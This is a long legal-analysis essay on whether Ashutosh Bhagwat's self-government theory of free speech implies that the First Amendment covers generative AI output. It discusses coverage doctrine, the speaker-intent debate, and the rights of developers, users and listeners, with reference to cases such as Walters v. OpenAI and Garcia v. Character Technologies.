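# Ashutosh Bhagwat's First Amendment Theory and the Status of Generative AI Output

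## What Bhagwat has written and what the AI question asks

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". American lawyers disagree about whether that rule covers the output of generative AI, meaning the text, images or sound that a system such as ChatGPT produces in response to a prompt. Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, has written about free speech for three decades and has recently focused on social media. His general theory bears on the AI dispute, but no text has been found in which he addresses it, so anyone who cites him for a position on AI output is probably drawing an inference from his work on other subjects.

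### Coverage and protection

The question comes before a court when a legislature restricts what a chatbot may say. In *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, the advocacy group TechFreedom opposes such laws, including bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. Suppose a state bans expert advice from AI, and a company that runs a chatbot sues. The judge must decide two separate questions.

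One question is coverage, which means whether the First Amendment applies at all. If it does, the court must test the law against it. A city that tickets a driver for parking beside a fire hydrant faces no First Amendment test, because parking there expresses nothing. If the city ticketed her for the political sticker on her bumper, the First Amendment would apply and the city would have to defend the ticket under it.

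The other is protection, which is whether the restriction fails that test and is struck down. A city might ban loudspeakers on residential streets after midnight. A singer with an amplifier is engaged in covered speech, so the city has to justify the ban. It will probably succeed, since people need to sleep and the singer can perform at noon, and her singing would then be covered but not protected from that rule.

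Courts apply the test most strictly to laws that discriminate by viewpoint and least strictly to laws that ignore content. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that these distinctions also apply to AI. A law against chatbots that criticize the governor would discriminate by viewpoint. A law against chatbots that discuss elections at all would discriminate by content but not by viewpoint, and a cap on the hours a chatbot service may operate would do neither.

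In *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers*, Bhagwat (2025) writes that the First Amendment protects all speech from government censorship except for a few narrow categories such as obscenity, child pornography and threats of violence. He includes hate speech and deliberate lies in that protection, though people can still sue over defamation and fraud. Courts almost always strike down laws that single out protected speech for its content, and especially for its viewpoint.

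Whether the First Amendment covers AI output largely determines how strong a justification a state needs to regulate it. A ban on expert advice from chatbots targets one type of content, so the state will struggle to defend it if the output is covered, although it could argue from the old licensing rules for doctors and lawyers. If the output is not covered, the state needs little more than a rational reason for the law.

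No appellate court has settled whether a language model's output is speech under the First Amendment. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) calls *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the first case to face the question. The trial judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech, and the parties settled in January 2026 (*The Listener's First Amendment*). Scholars were still arguing in late November 2026, when *Silicon Speech* (Lensing, 2026) reported on a debate at Vanderbilt Law School among three First Amendment experts over whether, and how far, the Constitution protects AI speech from regulation.

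### Bhagwat's theory of free speech

Bhagwat clerked for Judge Richard Posner and then for Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy, taught at UC Hastings for seventeen years, and moved to UC Davis in 2011. His faculty page, UC Davis School of Law's *Ashutosh Bhagwat*, lists work on constitutional rights, telecommunications and energy law, and free speech is by far the largest subject. He often writes about the link between speech and democracy, including in the articles *Free Speech Without Democracy* (2015) and *The Democratic First Amendment* (2016) and the book *Our Democratic First Amendment* (2020).

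Bhagwat holds the self-government theory that free speech deserves protection chiefly because citizens need it to govern themselves. *Killing the Messenger* (Bhagwat, 2025), which defends social media platforms against most proposals to regulate them, summarizes the theory in its eighth chapter and refers readers to his 2020 book for the detail.

In *Some Ways Forward*, Bhagwat (2025) starts from the premise that no democracy works without free speech, and that the primary reason for protecting expression in the United States is to advance democratic self-governance. He then gives two arguments that government is always the gravest threat to free expression, a conclusion he admits is controversial.

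The first concerns motive. Elected officials want to stay in office, and unelected officials depend on elected ones. Public discussion of officials' conduct threatens their hold on power more than anything else, because it can expose mistakes and wrongdoing to voters. Officials who regulate public debate therefore always have a reason to skew it. Bhagwat grants that many resist the temptation, but he thinks perhaps the main purpose of free speech guarantees is to obstruct those who do not.

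His second argument is that governments have coercive powers that platform owners lack. Elon Musk could apparently ban the word "cisgender" from X, but he could not arrest users who objected, and they could move to another platform. By contrast, Germany's law on illegal online content allows fines of up to 50 million euros, an Indian statute allows up to seven years in prison, and in September 2024 Brazil's supreme court upheld an order that blocked X nationwide.

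The comparison is the step most open to attack. A critic can reply that leaving a dominant platform is hard when everyone else stays, and that a company with a billion users shapes debate even without a police force. Bhagwat does support some regulation of platforms. He wants antitrust and contract law enforced against them, and he is inclined to accept a federal statute giving users an internal appeal when a platform removes their posts. But he does not accept that private power justifies giving officials control over content.

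On this theory, the most valuable speech is about public affairs, above all about the people who hold or seek office. European and Californian law let people demand the deletion of personal data. In discussing data privacy, Bhagwat worries that someone planning to run for local office could have damaging records erased before announcing. Voters would lose facts they need, and the loss would be the same whether those facts were in a newspaper column or a database. He writes that "information undergirds public discourse" and that nobody can know in advance which information will matter to it.

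That last observation may help with a standard difficulty for self-government theories: they seem to leave out art, entertainment and most ordinary conversation. Bhagwat plainly wants to include them. He endorses the Supreme Court decision that struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, and he says that the types of legal content people look at are largely none of the government's business. He does not derive this from self-government in the chapter. But if officials cannot be trusted to tell politically relevant speech from irrelevant speech, the safest course is not to let them decide, so broad protection follows from a fairly narrow premise.

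In Bhagwat's theory, citizens both speak and weigh what others say. In the closing pages of *Embracing the Unknown*, Bhagwat (2025) quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's line that "public discussion is a political duty" and praises social media for letting the wider public back into a conversation that editors and experts used to control. In his chapter on gatekeepers, he turns to the audience. Many critics want platforms to filter out falsehoods, as the big newspapers and television networks supposedly once did. Bhagwat answers that somebody must then decide whom to trust, and that in the end each person has to decide that alone. He rejects the model of elite gatekeepers as inconsistent with First Amendment principles.

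### The search for a text on AI

Bhagwat's faculty publication list, as of July 2026, contains no title on artificial intelligence. Three web searches and a news search, the last in early December 2026, also found nothing by him on the subject. The searches did not cover SSRN (the repository where law professors post drafts), interviews, or court briefs. They also did not cover the contents of *The Elgar Companion to Freedom of Speech and Expression*, which he edited with Alan Chen, or of *Technology, Analogies, and Legal Reasoning*, a 2023 magazine piece that could discuss AI, judging by its title. He may therefore have written about AI output, but any claim about his position on it still needs a citation.

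Some of Bhagwat's titles could be mistaken for work on AI output. Between 2021 and 2023 he published three articles in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, including *Do Platforms Have Editorial Rights?*, but all three concern social media companies, which mostly carry what other people write. *When Speech Is Not "Speech"* sounds like an article on First Amendment coverage, but it dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The titles of two recent pieces, *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* (2025) and *The Right to an Audience* (2026, with Enrique Armijo), refer to listeners' interests but not to machines.

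*Killing the Messenger* is recent enough to have covered chatbots, but its chapter titles do not mention them, and neither the reform chapter nor the conclusion discusses generative AI. The book does discuss deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or videos of real people, as material that users post and platforms host. Bhagwat groups sexually explicit deepfakes with threats and intimate images published without consent. He urges Congress to consider seriously a bill that would make platforms take reasonable steps against such content or risk losing their legal immunity for it. His concern is the injury to the person depicted, and his argument does not depend on whether software made the picture.

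Two passages come closer to the AI question. In one, Bhagwat says that the default should be against rules aimed specifically at social media "or for that matter other new technologies", a phrase that seems to include generative AI. He gives two reasons for this default, and they do not apply equally well to AI. One is that the technology changes so fast that regulators cannot predict which harms it will cause in a few years. That applies to chatbots at least as strongly as to Facebook, whether or not their output counts as speech. But it is advice to legislators, and a court could not strike down a statute because of it. The other reason, which Bhagwat puts first, is that "social media is media", so regulating it is regulating speech. Applying this reason to chatbots assumes that their output is speech, which is the question in dispute.

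The default disfavors only new rules for a particular technology. Bhagwat is emphatic that long-standing general law, including tort law (civil suits over injuries), binds technology firms like everyone else. By the same reasoning, an ordinary negligence suit against a chatbot company would start from a better position than a statute written for chatbots, though Bhagwat does not appear to have drawn this inference himself.

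The second passage is about film. In 1915 the Supreme Court held that motion pictures were not constitutionally protected "speech", which left states free to censor them. Bhagwat suggests that a panic about the new medium may have contributed to the ruling (in 1909 the *New York Times* ran an article headlined "Moving Pictures as Helps to Crime"), and he counts the ruling among the errors that Americans should not repeat. The Court abandoned it in 1952.

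An analogy between chatbots and film does not establish Bhagwat's opinion on chatbots. The analogy has some force, because judges once denied coverage to film, a medium that later generations came to regard as obviously expressive. But nobody in 1915 doubted that people had written, acted in and directed the films, whereas it is unclear whether any person meant to say what is in a chatbot's answer.

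### The two questions behind a claim of coverage

In September 2026 the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held a panel on AI and free speech in a House office building. The moderator, Cristiano Lima-Strong of Bloomberg Government, read out the First Amendment and then a text message from his wife about the topic: "But it's not people?" Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that neither extreme was right and that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive.

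Evelyn Mary Aswad sorts the competing positions in an April 2026 article in the Journal of Free Speech Law. Some scholars base protection on AI users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech. Others deny that these rights extend to AI output. Scholars also disagree about whether the companies that make the systems have free speech rights in the output. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), rejects the common assumption that output so similar to speech must be somebody's protected speech.

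Anyone who claims that the First Amendment covers generative AI output must answer two questions. The first is whether the Amendment applies only when someone intended to convey something to someone else. If so, it is hard to argue that a chatbot's answer is covered unless a human intention can be found behind it. The second is whose rights are at stake: those of the developer that trained the system or offers it to the public, the user who typed the prompt, or the listener who reads the answer. The user and the listener are often the same person.

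## Whether speech needs a speaker who means it

### The test for conduct

In 1970 a college student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down outside his apartment, with a peace symbol in black tape on each side. The state convicted him of misusing the flag, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Spence v. Washington* (1974). Hanging a flag is conduct, so the justices needed a reason to treat it as speech. They pointed out that the student intended to convey a particular message and that people who saw the flag were likely to understand it. Courts still use those two conditions to decide when the First Amendment covers conduct.

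Much AI output would probably fail the first condition. When a chatbot explains photosynthesis, nobody at the company that trained it had that explanation in mind, and the user who asked did not know the answer.

The Court relaxed the intent condition in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade had refused to let the group march under its own banner, and the Massachusetts courts had ordered them to admit it. The Supreme Court sided with the organizers, even though the parade had no single message and they had been lenient about whom they let in. It reasoned that if the First Amendment required a clear message, it would never protect Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. After *Hurley*, a state is unlikely to succeed by arguing that a chatbot's poem has no definite meaning. But Pollock's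 paintings and Carroll's verse had human creators, so the state can still argue that nobody is expressing anything through the chatbot's poem.

Lawyers dispute whether either case governs ordinary words. As Bhagwat observes in *When Speech Is Not "Speech"* (2017), the cases that explore the limits of coverage all concern expressive conduct. The Court has assumed that any use of language is speech, and he knew of no case in which it had examined that assumption. A supporter of coverage can rely on the assumption and argue that no test of intent applies because the output is text. The journalist Benjamin Wittes took roughly this position in 2023 when he called ChatGPT's output "undeniably speech", a remark that Salib quotes and disputes. An opponent can reply that judges never had to ask about intent because, until recently, nearly every sentence came from a person.

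### What Bhagwat makes coverage depend on

Bhagwat wrote the 2017 article because he thought First Amendment coverage had expanded too far. The Court was treating all communication as speech and refusing to recognize new exceptions. Because the Court was also strict toward laws that single out content, this would make it nearly impossible to regulate the sale of personal data. He proposes limiting coverage to "collective, communicative activity that has relevance to democratic citizenship". He derives this limit from the First Amendment's press, assembly and petition rights, which all involve people acting together as citizens, and he infers that speech does too.

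The speaker's purpose matters to the "communicative" part of the definition. Bhagwat concludes that solitary prayer, private diaries and talking to oneself are not constitutional speech, because none of them inherently involves "intentionally sending a message to an audience". A diary may shape its writer's values, but so may running a marathon, which no one considers speech. He does allow that notes for a future article might get some protection as a step toward producing speech.

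Bhagwat argues that the First Amendment covers only communication that is relevant to self-government, which he defines broadly enough to include science, culture, religion and private conversations that form people's values. Navigation charts and chainsaw instructions are not covered because they are purely functional. Most professional advice is also not covered when a regulator is only enforcing ordinary competence. Conversion therapy, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation, is a harder case because it has an ideological side, and he wants courts to demand substantial evidence of harm.

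These examples do not settle the AI question, because a private diary lacks a reader, while a chatbot's answer has one but arguably lacks a writer. When Bhagwat excludes language that is not communicative, he is thinking of a missing audience. His later work also assumes a speaker. At a George Washington Law Review symposium on social media, he argued that speech is meaningful only when speakers can reach their intended audience.

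Bhagwat (2012) focuses on content in *Details: Specific Facts and the First Amendment*. He notes that the most famous judicial statements about free speech, such as Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's "free trade in ideas", concern ideas and opinions, not true facts. He proposes giving specific facts full protection only when they contribute meaningfully to self-government. Other facts would get intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show a strong interest that outweighs the value of the speech.

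Paul Horwitz, who reviewed a draft for the legal website Jotwell, compared a scientist's paper on a rare genetic disease, which contains confidential patient information, with a crank's letter to a newspaper calling climate science a conspiracy. Under Bhagwat's approach, the letter deserves more protection. Horwitz objected that public opinion rests on facts, and that "Opinions are plentiful and cheap; good facts are hard to come by." The objection matters for chatbots because people often ask them for facts.

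Bhagwat's position on coverage appears to have shifted between 2012 and 2017. In a 2012 companion article on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a Supreme Court case about prescription records, he called personal data "unquestionably speech" and thought that denying it all constitutional protection would be too stingy. He warned that if disclosing information were not speech, many news reports would lose protection as well. By 2017 he had placed most commercial sales of personal data outside coverage, so that a state need make only a minimal showing of harm to regulate them. Anyone who cites him on factual output should therefore specify which article they mean.

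### Three arguments that nobody is speaking

Salib argues that AI output is not protected speech because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating it. An AI system has no such rights. The developer is not communicating, because it built the system to produce almost anything, including opinions that its staff have never considered or would reject. Salib compares this to a child's remarks, which are not the parents' speech. The user is not speaking either, since asking a question does not make someone the author of the answer. Salib accepts, however, that weaker protection may apply when a state regulates listening or the tools people use to produce speech.

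Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), agree that today's programs have no rights of their own. But they are inclined to think the output is protected, partly because of the creators' rights and more because users have rights to speak and to listen. This challenges Salib's starting point, because if a listener's right is enough to protect the output, showing that it has no speaker does not prove it is unprotected.

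Salib's point about users is also stronger for some prompts than for others. A user who asks about tax brackets has written none of the answer, while a journalist who drafts an opinion piece and has a chatbot tighten it has written nearly all of the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* borrows a test from copyright law for such cases, under which a person is the author to the extent that the output follows predictably from their choices.

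A test of authorship would be hard to apply because a court can rarely tell from the final text how much of it a person wrote. If a state punished a pamphlet and claimed that a machine produced it, the pamphleteer might have to hand over drafts and prompts before a court would consider the First Amendment. Someone who had used no AI could face the same demand. Excluding machine output could therefore burden human authors, which is a reason to presume coverage when authorship is uncertain, although it does not make machine output speech.

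Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue in *Speech Certainty* (2025) that something is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. They think nobody had needed to state this principle before. In conventional software, the programmer sets the rules that determine the output. In machine learning, the system derives its behavior from data, and its programmers can never be certain what it will produce. Austin and Levy conclude that the output is not the programmers' speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in 2024 about platforms that leave moderation decisions to AI.

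*Hurley* is an awkward precedent for Austin and Levy. The Court held that a speaker may combine many voices without editing them into one exact message or creating each item. The organizers of a large parade could hardly have known every word on every banner. Austin and Levy could answer that the marchers knew what their own banners said, so someone was certain of each part. That seems to distinguish the parade from a chatbot. But a user who reads a chatbot's answer and then posts it online knows exactly what it says, so Austin and Levy's argument defeats at most the developer's claim at the moment the system generates the text.

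In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that large generative models lack intentionality, so their output is not speech in the sense that legal precedent requires. If the output is not speech, users cannot have a First Amendment right to receive it. They add that protecting the output would not advance the purposes of free speech, including self-government.

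The claim about intent is an old one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender and colleagues that likened language models to parrots stringing words together by probability. That description fits current systems less well, since they can pursue a goal through many steps. But progress in AI does not resolve the legal dispute. Even a model with intentions would have no constitutional rights under present law, and supporters of First Amendment coverage for AI output mostly do not claim that models have intentions. In the podcast episode *AI And Free Speech*, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer discuss whether output is protected even if AIs have "no self to express".

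The argument from purposes looks weaker. A voter who reads an accurate explanation of a ballot measure is better able to vote, whatever produced the explanation. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison could point to the harm from inaccurate explanations, but people also mislead voters, and the First Amendment covers much of what they say.

### Which premises fit Bhagwat's theory

Bhagwat is not known to endorse the following application of his general work. His 2017 definition of speech supports Salib's premise that speech is communication. Bhagwat describes this understanding of the word as requiring "both a speaker and an intended audience", and then adopts a communicative definition. Read literally, that requirement would exclude a chatbot's answer unless the developer or the user counts as the speaker.

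Bhagwat's reasons for the definition weigh against requiring a speaker who means what is said. He writes that a state which controls its citizens' knowledge, culture and values violates popular sovereignty. A state that banned chatbots from criticizing the governor would be attempting that kind of control, and the ban would harm voters whether or not an engineer had meant the criticism. Someone who takes those reasons seriously might read the speaker requirement as excluding diaries but not text that the public reads.

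In the companion article, Bhagwat counts credit reports, legal databases and the analyses that data-mining firms sell as speech, whether the information is raw or processed. He does not ask whether any employee knew the contents of a particular report. This suggests that he was willing to call information speech without tracing each item to a person's thought. The comparison with AI output is imperfect, because a database holds records that someone chose to collect, while a model may invent a fact.

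On the 2017 theory, a large share of chatbot output would fall outside coverage even if a person had written every word. Instructions for repairing a dishwasher resemble the chainsaw manual, and an incompetent answer about drug doses resembles malpractice. An explanation of a candidate's record would meet the theory's requirement of relevance to citizenship, and the lack of a speaker would decide coverage only for output like this. This coverage is narrower than Bhagwat's more recent distrust of officials would suggest. He could reconcile the two by letting judges draw the line, and in 2012 he accepted that judges would have to make hard calls about which facts matter to public debate.

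### A chatbot gives out a home address

Suppose a user asks where a named private person lives, and a chatbot gives the correct street address. A state then takes action against the chatbot's developer under a law that bans disclosing home addresses.

Under *Spence*, the user will understand the message, but nobody at the company intended to convey it. *Hurley* does not supply the missing intent, because it relaxed the requirement that a message be specific, and an address is already specific. If *Spence* does not apply to words, the address is speech and the law restricts it based on its content. Courts would normally apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

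Salib would say that no person with rights communicated the address. Austin and Levy would add that the developer did not know what its system would produce, and Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison would argue that the model meant nothing by its output. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would start from the user's interest in receiving the answer, but they could still find the law constitutional. If the chatbot copied the address from a web page, however, a person did publish it, and the dispute is partly about repeating that person's speech.

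The reasoning in *Details* does not depend on the speaker. A court would ask whether the address contributes to public discourse. A private person's address almost never does, so the law would face intermediate scrutiny and should normally survive. Events can change the answer. Bhagwat suggests that executives' contact information, though normally private, may become relevant to self-government during a corporate scandal, as with the protests over bonuses at the insurer AIG. Under the 2017 article, a private person's address would probably fall outside First Amendment coverage, though his example there was the commercial sale of data, and applying it to a single answer given to a single user extends his reasoning.

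The law probably survives under most of these approaches, and it might survive even if a human journalist had published the address. In *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, which First Amendment Watch discusses, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a statute that restricts publishing the home addresses of certain people who work in the justice system. The legislature passed it after a lawyer found a federal judge's address online and murdered her son. The court did not deny that the First Amendment applied, but it still upheld the statute against a journalist who wanted to publish a police director's address.

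The theories diverge more sharply if the chatbot reveals that a mayor lives outside the city she governs. That fact bears directly on her fitness for office, so it deserves full protection under *Details*. It is still nobody's speech on Salib's account, so the developer would have to rely on the weaker protection for listening and for tools.

### Intent to speak and fault for harm

A developer can be at fault for the harm a statement does without intending to convey it. Liability often depends on what the defendant knew, or should have known, about the statement's falsity or danger.

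*Walters v. OpenAI* was decided partly on state of mind. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused in the suit of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reader in the journalist's position would not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and other signs of error. It also found no adequate evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, had known the statement was false, or had recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Walters had also not shown recoverable damages.

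None of those findings establishes whether the output was OpenAI's speech. Intent to communicate and fault are separate issues. A newspaper that prints an honest mistake intends to communicate but may be blameless, and a company may be negligent in releasing a carelessly tested chatbot even if it intends to communicate nothing in particular. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, also separates protection from liability. He thinks much chatbot output is protected, but that the law can still punish some of its content, such as demonstrably false statements.

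Fault also plays little part in how Bhagwat treats sexual images published without consent. He places such images of private individuals outside First Amendment coverage because the intrusion adds nothing to political or cultural debate, not because the poster is misogynistic. The same reasoning could support a law against software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The fit is not exact, since he also stresses the betrayal of someone who shared a real picture, and a fabricated image may involve no such betrayal. But the intrusion would be similar, and a court could weigh it without asking whether anyone meant to say something.

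## Whose rights are at stake: developers, users and listeners

A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, so anyone who challenges a law regulating its output must rely on the rights of a person or a company. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida made this point in a May 2025 order, citing a 1983 case about a talking cat. Bhagwat has written about close equivalents of the developer, the user and the listener. The points below about chatbots are inferences from that work unless stated otherwise.

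### Developers and editorial rights

In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. It later recognized similar editorial rights for cable operators and, in *Hurley*, for parade organizers. A developer could start from these cases because they protect people who select and arrange what others have said.

In the abstract of his 2021 paper *Do Platforms Have Editorial Rights?*, posted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Bhagwat concludes that social media companies should have substantial editorial rights, though probably fewer than print newspapers have.

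In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered two state laws that restricted content moderation. Florida's law limited platforms' power to moderate posts by journalistic enterprises and posts by or about political candidates, and Texas's law forbade moderation based on viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had used the wrong test for a challenge to a whole statute. But a majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in compiling a feed such as Facebook's, even if the platform removes only a few posts, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of opinion. In *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* (2025), Bhagwat calls the majority's reasoning clearly correct.

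Bhagwat would still allow some regulation. He thinks a platform's right to carry speech the government dislikes should probably be stronger than its right to leave out material the government wants included, because silencing speech distorts public debate more than compelling it does. A state might therefore require platforms to display polling hours before an election, as long as they could say the notice came from the state, but it could not make them carry its ideology.

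The analogy between platforms and chatbots is weakest when applied to the material being edited. Each Facebook post has an author, who usually has First Amendment rights too. Bhagwat treats editorial rights as separate from the right to speak, because a law that overrides a platform's choices about other people's posts does not suppress the platform's own speech. A language model generates a chatbot's answer, and if nobody is the author of that answer, it is unclear whose speech the developer is editing.

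One of Bhagwat's reasons for editorial rights seems to apply to developers. He thinks public debate gains when publishers offer consistent products with distinct outlooks, as Fox News and CNN do, and people can choose among them. Companies that train their chatbots to be blunt about politics, or to avoid it, give users a similar choice. But he also defends platforms because they let citizens talk to one another and form groups, which people can't do in a private conversation with a chatbot.

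The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argue that developers make expressive choices when they train a model. They made the argument in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case before Judge Conway. Suppose a company pays people to rate draft answers about abortion and tells them to reward answers that present both sides. The company has decided how its chatbot will treat abortion, even though it wrote none of the answers.

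This argument works better for deliberate policies than for accidents. OpenAI presumably had no policy of accusing radio hosts of embezzlement, so ChatGPT's false statement about Mark Walters did not reflect an editorial decision. A law that punished the company for its policy on answering questions about abortion would interfere with its choices much more directly than a defamation suit over that mistake would.

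Justice Barrett raised a similar issue in her *Moody* concurrence. She joined the majority but doubted that a human being makes the expressive choice when a platform uses an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful. She did not resolve the question. The doubt is greater for a chatbot developer, because the model generates the wording of every answer. The developer's best reply is probably to point to specific instructions that its staff wrote and the model followed.

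### Users and the making of speech

Users often have a simpler claim, because many are preparing to say something themselves. In 2015 Bhagwat examined laws that restrict the making of speech before anyone communicates it, such as bans on recording public officials, limits on tattoo parlors, and "ag-gag" laws against documenting farm operations. He concluded that such laws raise serious First Amendment problems, because the right to communicate would mean little if the state could stop people from producing anything to communicate. The Constitution's protection of the press also gives a textual and historical basis for protecting production.

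A candidate who prompts a chatbot for a campaign leaflet fits this reasoning well. She intends to distribute the leaflet, and a ban on the tool would make her speech harder to produce. The prompt took only ten seconds to type, but that matters little. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes rulings that protected equally small acts. One federal appeals court protected a single click to "like" a Facebook page, and another protected pressing the record button to film the police.

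The recording case also suggests that a user can claim First Amendment protection without having written the chatbot's words. The court protected the filming of a police officer even though the person filming did not write what the officer said. A state could reply that the officer, unlike a chatbot, was a person speaking.

Bhagwat's argument covers materials that their makers intend to disseminate, but many people prompt a chatbot with no such intention. A man who asks about his rash, or chats because he is lonely, is not making anything for an audience, so he would have to rely on his rights as a listener.

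Bhagwat also accepts more regulation of producing speech than of communicating it, because producing speech can involve harmful conduct. Typing a prompt usually harms nobody, which strengthens the user's claim to protection. But a fake nude picture of a colleague may do harm as soon as it exists, so a state would have a stronger case for regulating its creation.

Bhagwat has recently extended the idea to data. At the October 2025 symposium summarized by The George Washington Law Review, he suggested that the personal data behind targeted advertising are protected "speech inputs", though subject to stricter limits for minors. This is hard to reconcile with his 2017 view that the First Amendment does not cover most commercial sales of personal data. A developer might call its training data a speech input too, but that would work only if the model's output is speech.

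### Listeners, willing and unwilling

The right to receive information dates largely from *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law requiring the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. As Bhagwat points out in *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, the foreigners who mailed the propaganda almost certainly had no First Amendment right to do so, and the Court based its decision on the addressees' right to receive it.

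In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court relied partly on the right to receive information and ideas when it held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), it let consumers challenge a rule against advertising prescription drug prices, even though no pharmacist had joined the suit.

*Lamont* is the most helpful of these cases for chatbot users, because it protected readers when the sender had no rights. But a person had written the propaganda and meant something by it. In the pharmacy case, the Court said that the right to receive exists "where a speaker exists". A state defending a law on chatbots could quote those words and argue that a chatbot's answer has no speaker.

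Bhagwat's 2025 article gives the state some support. He describes expression as a joint activity of speakers and audiences, in which listening without a speaker is as meaningless as speaking without an audience. He criticizes the Court for assuming that willing speakers existed in the pharmacy case, even though pharmacists had an obvious interest in avoiding price competition. This passage poses a problem for anyone who cites him in support of a freestanding right to receive machine output.

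But Bhagwat was writing about speech that has an author. He complains that courts ignore how rules made for listeners affect speakers. The Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule for broadcasters, gave people who were personally attacked on air a right to reply. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 for the sake of the audience. Bhagwat argues that it led stations to avoid controversy, so audiences heard less about public issues. A law requiring chatbots to be fair to every politician could have the same effect if developers responded by making their chatbots refuse political questions.

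Most of the article concerns unwilling listeners. Bhagwat would give them a strong right against the government, which generally could not force its ideology on them. They have no constitutional right against private speakers, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. But he thinks the government may help them be left alone.

Bhagwat thinks how far the law may go to protect unwilling listeners depends on the audience. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected a church that picketed a soldier's funeral with hateful signs. Bhagwat agrees with the result because the protest addressed the public, and silencing it to protect the soldier's father would have deprived willing listeners. But he thinks a properly drafted law could punish a Colorado man who kept sending Facebook messages to a musician after she repeatedly blocked him, whether or not the messages were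 threatening, because they were aimed at one person who had refused them.

Bhagwat argues that only listeners may refuse a message. The state may not decide for them which messages are unwelcome, since officials would use that power against speech they dislike. He took the same position when previewing *The Right to an Audience*, his forthcoming article with Enrique Armijo. The George Washington Law Review reports that he said a speaker keeps the right to reach listeners who are silent, and that the state may not presume they are unwilling. He added that the state may not shield minors from protected speech, apart from obscene material.

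*Unchosen Listening* (2025), a commentary from the symposium where Bhagwat presented his article on listeners, warns against treating mutual consent as the core of free speech. A user who asks a chatbot a question has consented to the exchange, but passers-by have not agreed to hear a street protest. If consent determined what counts as core speech, a chat with a fictional character could rank above the protest.

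### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The listener theory came before a judge in *Garcia*. In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. He mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. According to his mother's complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged last messages with one of the characters, and died by suicide.

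His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman found this an interesting choice because the company had not relied on its own right to publish, at least as the judge described the defense.

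The district court allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' rights. Litigants normally cannot assert someone else's rights, but courts have long made exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to what they sell. Judge Conway compared the company to a beer vendor who challenged an Oklahoma law that banned sales of weak beer to young men but allowed them to young women.

The company still had to show that users were receiving speech, and Judge Conway was "not prepared" to rule that they were "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, which the First Amendment protects, but she wanted to know how they were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".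 Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that she also relied on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*.

Judge Conway, then, did not accept that a right to receive speech made the output speech. But she did not reject outright Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's argument from listeners' rights. She decided only that the defendants had not yet made their case.

Supporters of First Amendment coverage objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called its implication unfortunate, and the free speech group FIRE, in its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, called the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the EFF and CDT filed their brief supporting that request.

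Legal Newsline reports that Judge Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. Google remained in the case because the complaint plausibly alleged that it had supplied part of the product and knowingly helped put a defective product on the market. The alleged defect was that the chatbots seemed human. They stuttered, displayed dots as if typing, and often claimed to be real people. A court might hold a company liable for such features without objecting to any opinion a chatbot expressed, although in a conversation it is hard to separate how something is said from what is said.

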